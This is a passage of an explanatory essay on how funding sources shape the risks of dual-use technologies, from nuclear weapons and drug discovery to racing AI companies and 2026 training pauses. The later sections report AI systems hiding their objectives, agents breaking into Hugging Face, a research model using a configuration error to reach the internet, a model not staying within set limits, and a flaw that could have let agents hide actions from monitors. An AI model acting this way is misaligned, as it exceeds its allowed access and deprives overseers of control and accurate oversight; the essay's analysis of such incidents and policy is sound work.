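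Readiness can also conflict with safety in peacetime. In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had stopped one of them from exploding. The United States went on to fit its weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without permission. Each side was safer if the other's weapons were harder to misuse, and Klyman and Piliero write in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union.

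State control has kept the number of countries with nuclear weapons small. In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever had them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

### Medicines and the tools behind them

A company that sells cures has no reason to build a weapon, but its methods for finding drugs can also find poisons. Urbina and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Their company's software normally rewarded molecules that might treat a disease and penalised toxic ones. When they rewarded toxicity instead, the software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and turning one into a working weapon would take much more work. Nobody had paid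 for a weapons tool, but the software could identify poisons because drug companies want to avoid harming patients.

Protective research carries risks too. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, which scientists were studying in a laboratory in the building where she worked. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before he could be tried, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

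### AI and its customers

An AI developer earns more from a model that can do many jobs, work for hours without help and reach many customers. These features are also useful to criminals and hostile governments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. A few of the attacks succeeded. A commercial product could do much of the hacking, so the hackers did not need a weapons programme of their own.

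Customers' demand for autonomy also affects how companies build AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. If those models were unreliable, they could weaken the work meant to keep later models under control. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure the problem might decline.

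The company has a commercial reason to continue anyway. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the company's plan as depending on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The article also reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this. New shareholders could not stop the plan by voting, because the founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters.

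### How buyers steer innovation

The economist Daron Acemoglu theorized that innovators work on whatever they expect to be most profitable, so a larger market attracts more research. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) tested this by following the American drug market as the population aged. It found that when the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1 percent, the number of new drugs of that type rose by about 4 percent. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois and colleagues, 2015) found a rise of only about a quarter of 1 percent for the same market growth. Both results support the theory, but they differ greatly on how strongly money influences research.

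The market can lead companies in a harmful direction when the harm is an externality. Suppose an AI company can build one of two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Product | Company's profit | Expected harm to others | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that never asks for approval | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Agent that asks before risky steps | 7 | 1 | 6 |

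The company will build the agent that never asks, although the one that asks is better for society. If the company had to pay for a share *x* of the harm, it would switch when 10 − 8*x* is less than 7 − *x*, which means when *x* is above about 43 percent. A law could therefore change what the company builds without making it pay for all the harm.

Governments can ignore harm to others in the same way. A state that builds bombs to deter its enemies has little reason to consider the harm to foreigners, or the cost to later taxpayers of cleaning up the factories.

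### Racing for a prize

Competition can make companies or states less careful than any of them would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that each want to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

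A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. Suppose everyone knows the leader's capability advantage, *Δ*, and the leader chooses safety level *s*.

- The second team can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its expected payoff.
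- If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It will cut safety and win if *e* × *s* is greater than *Δ*.

The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (*Δ*) | Low enmity (*e* = 0.25) | Medium enmity (*e* = 0.5) | Highest enmity (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
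| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Close races between bitter rivals are the most dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can raise the risk, and that the risk rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by companies to give away much of any enormous profit. This promise makes winning less valuable and losing less painful.

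The model assumes that one team takes the whole prize and that greater safety always means slower progress. It leaves out courts and customers who prefer a safe product. It fits a race to build one decisive system better than today's market, where several companies sell similar AI models.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three companies. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

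| | Three companies racing | One rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose how strongly the companies respond to the prize so that they would race that fast. His finding that the prize explains most of the speed therefore depends on his assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no response to the prize, however strong, produces the race he assumes.

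The model is more useful for comparing policies. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a rule for all three. The rule would also have to be severe. Gan's equations imply that for almost six years, each company would put about 0.06 percent of its computing power into more capable AI, instead of 50 percent.

Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because nobody could get ahead. This differs from the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous because Armstrong and his co-authors let teams learn how far ahead their rivals are, while Gan lets them use their rivals' work. Real companies publish late and keep some discoveries secret, so Gan's result is an ideal case.

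There is some experimental evidence that rivalry leads people to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices were linked to their opponents' choices and to the fear of falling behind. But the level of risk, which Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to test, made no clear difference, and neither did participants' general willingness to take risks. A game between two people is also weak evidence about how companies with boards, lawyers and customers behave.

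Some critics deny that racing is in each side's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that countries overestimate what they would gain by winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. It adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If these critics are right, better information about the risks could slow a race without enforcement, but if racing is each side's best choice, only a binding agreement would.

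### Slower adoption and earlier protection

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast society should adopt a technology whose dangers it does not yet understand. They assume that a disaster might reveal the danger and that some industries could not then easily return to their old methods. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 8 percent, and after ten years to less than 3 percent.

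In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible harm grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly, because society has more to lose. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not pay for all the harm. Taxing every use at the same rate helps but is generally not enough, since a mistake in a power grid does more damage than one in an advertisement. The case for waiting would be weaker if society could learn about the dangers only by using the technology.

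*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) instead recommends changing the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up those that reduce risk and, where necessary, delaying those that increase it. Governments could, for example, install systems that detect any new virus in sewage before tools for designing viruses become cheap and easy to use. Private investors are unlikely to pay for this, for the same reasons they spend little on protection generally. Funders would also have to recognise in advance which technologies will protect people. They would probably have judged drug-discovery software to be protective before Urbina and colleagues reversed its goal.

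### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely matches the race model, in which the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger.

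Both leading companies nevertheless paused some work after security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety. In August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

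OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered training of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

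OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It had first set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems. They found several, including routes to the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and blocked internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

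In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down. In October, the company explained its position to investors in its prospectus. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

These events show that commercial pressure does not prevent every pause. OpenAI gave up a product launch and weeks of training while its rivals were selling competing models. But the companies stopped after something had gone wrong, and the known pauses lasted days or weeks. The dangers also threatened the companies themselves, since a company whose agents attack other firms can lose customers and face lawsuits. Anthropic was less willing to act alone on the wider danger of developing AI too fast, where most of the benefit of restraint would go to others. The theory of externalities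 predicts this, though two companies in one year are a small sample.

Long computing contracts make a longer pause more difficult. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available. If the computers stood idle for 11 days, Anthropic would waste about $1.1 billion. It could avoid much of that loss by using them to serve customers instead of training models, so a pause would probably hurt it more by giving rivals time. OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November, but the pauses may not have caused this, since customers had also been unenthusiastic about its newest model.

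The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, does little to change these incentives. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. Safety work alone has a limited effect in Gan's model, where the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent if all three companies spend a quarter of their computing power on safety but keep racing.

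### When companies are safer than states

Companies have reasons for caution that a secret state programme lacks. Anthropic told investors that a safety failure could damage its brand and finances. The company could also face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some safety work, such as protecting customers' data, also helps sales.

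A company with many customers can even resist a government that wants fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision in September. A warhead contractor could hardly do the same, because it would have no other buyer. Even so, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might drive customers away.

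State programmes have caused serious harm in secret. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet state ran the laboratory, investigated the deaths and controlled the newspapers, so nobody independent could hold it responsible. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), the state's wider biological weapons programme stayed hidden until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989.

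The United States has also left large costs to later taxpayers. At Hanford, where it made plutonium, about 200 million litres of radioactive waste remain in underground tanks, some of which have leaked. The Trump administration wants to cut yearly spending on cleaning up old weapons sites from $8.6 billion to $8.2 billion in 2027, and Liang reports that the saving would help pay for new nuclear weapons.

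Private ownership does not guarantee better behaviour. In 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, which had run one of the Manhattan Project's enrichment plants. The company settled the Indian government's claims for $470 million, a small sum for such a large disaster. Nobody has comparable counts of accidents in state and commercial programmes, so we cannot tell from these cases which are safer on average. In each case, the people in danger could neither inspect the work nor make its owners pay for all the harm.

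### Levers for each source of money

Governments have different ways to control a technology depending on who pays for it.

| Lever | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Weapons that only the state buys | Governments can hide budgets or ask again later |
| Conditions on research grants | Publicly funded biology | Private laboratories can continue |
| Market approval | Products that companies want to sell | Regulators may not consider misuse |
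| Liability | Harm that a court can trace to a company | A disaster can cost more than the company is worth |
| Chip export controls | Training of the most advanced AI models | Companies and smugglers look for ways round them |
| Treaties | Weapons with few makers and visible factories | Members may cheat or leave |

A legislature can stop a state from developing a weapon by refusing to fund it. In 2004 Congress refused to fund a nuclear bomb for destroying deep bunkers, and the government gave up the project the next year. But later legislatures can reverse such a decision. Liang reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration has asked for $100 million in 2027 for early work on new weapons, one of which is probably a modern bunker-buster.

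Research grants give governments similar control over some biological research. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, but it could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. It resumed funding three years later. Withholding federal money would have little effect on AI, because federal contracts and grants are small compared with private investment.

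Market approval is powerful in medicine because a company earns nothing from a drug until the regulator approves it. But the regulator checks whether the drug is safe for patients, not whether someone could misuse the method that produced it. Some writers reviewed by Hatz propose a broader test for AI, based on nuclear safety rules. Developers would have to show that specified risks were below agreed limits, which could include the risks of misuse and loss of control. The test would have to apply before a company used a model internally, since OpenAI's September incident involved a research model.

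Liability does not require regulators to predict each danger, but it fails when the damage is too large to pay for. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. Compulsory insurance and government cover deal with this problem for nuclear reactors, but the law limits what reactor owners must pay, which weakens their reason to prevent the worst accidents.

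Chip export controls rely on advanced AI needing equipment that few countries can make. Private money works against these controls because the seller profits from every chip it exports. Klyman and Piliero complain that Nvidia has repeatedly got round American controls. The controls also don't affect models that people can already download, and as the cost of copying an older model falls, so does the number of chips needed to do it.

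### How well arms control transfers to AI

Nuclear arms control is easier because only a few states own the weapons and inspectors can visit the large factories involved. AI development is mostly private and widely spread. Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. They also argue that the same AI model can help a chemist or a terrorist, whereas civil and military nuclear work are clearly separate. They overstate that separation, because enrichment plants can make either fuel or weapons material. But inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and AI has no equivalent measurement.

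In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) goes further and claims that powerful AI is many times harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were. The paper is preliminary and relies on an index he created himself, so it is better evidence that the obstacles exist than of how large they are.

Treaties can allow inspections of private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers commercial chemical plants as well as armies. Any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice, and the accused country cannot refuse. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because it thought violators could still hide their work. According to Wasil and colleagues, it also worried that inspections would expose companies' commercial secrets. AI companies would have the same worry about their models,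 so an AI treaty would need inspectors who can check how a company uses its computers without learning how its models work.

Even good inspections depend on political support. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish anyone. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022. The following year it suspended the treaty that allowed them, citing Western support for Ukraine.

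Countries also reject treaties that would preserve a rival's advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union suspected that the plan was meant to keep it from catching up. An American proposal to freeze AI development could look much the same to China. Hatz reports that one group of researchers thinks the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the weapons.

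The most promising feature of nuclear arms control to copy is its focus on physical materials. Large data centres are easier to find than software, and inspectors could check how many advanced chips they contain. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and someone can copy a finished model without the machines that trained it. Vermeer concludes that a system like the nuclear one might suit dangerous AI that needs large resources, while widely accessible dangerous AI has more in common with genetic engineering. As copying gets easier, more AI will become widely accessible.

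Agreements can also limit what countries do with a technology they all have. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows rockets, and it makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI. It would suit a privately funded industry, because a government that was responsible for its companies' accidents abroad would have a reason to supervise those companies at home.
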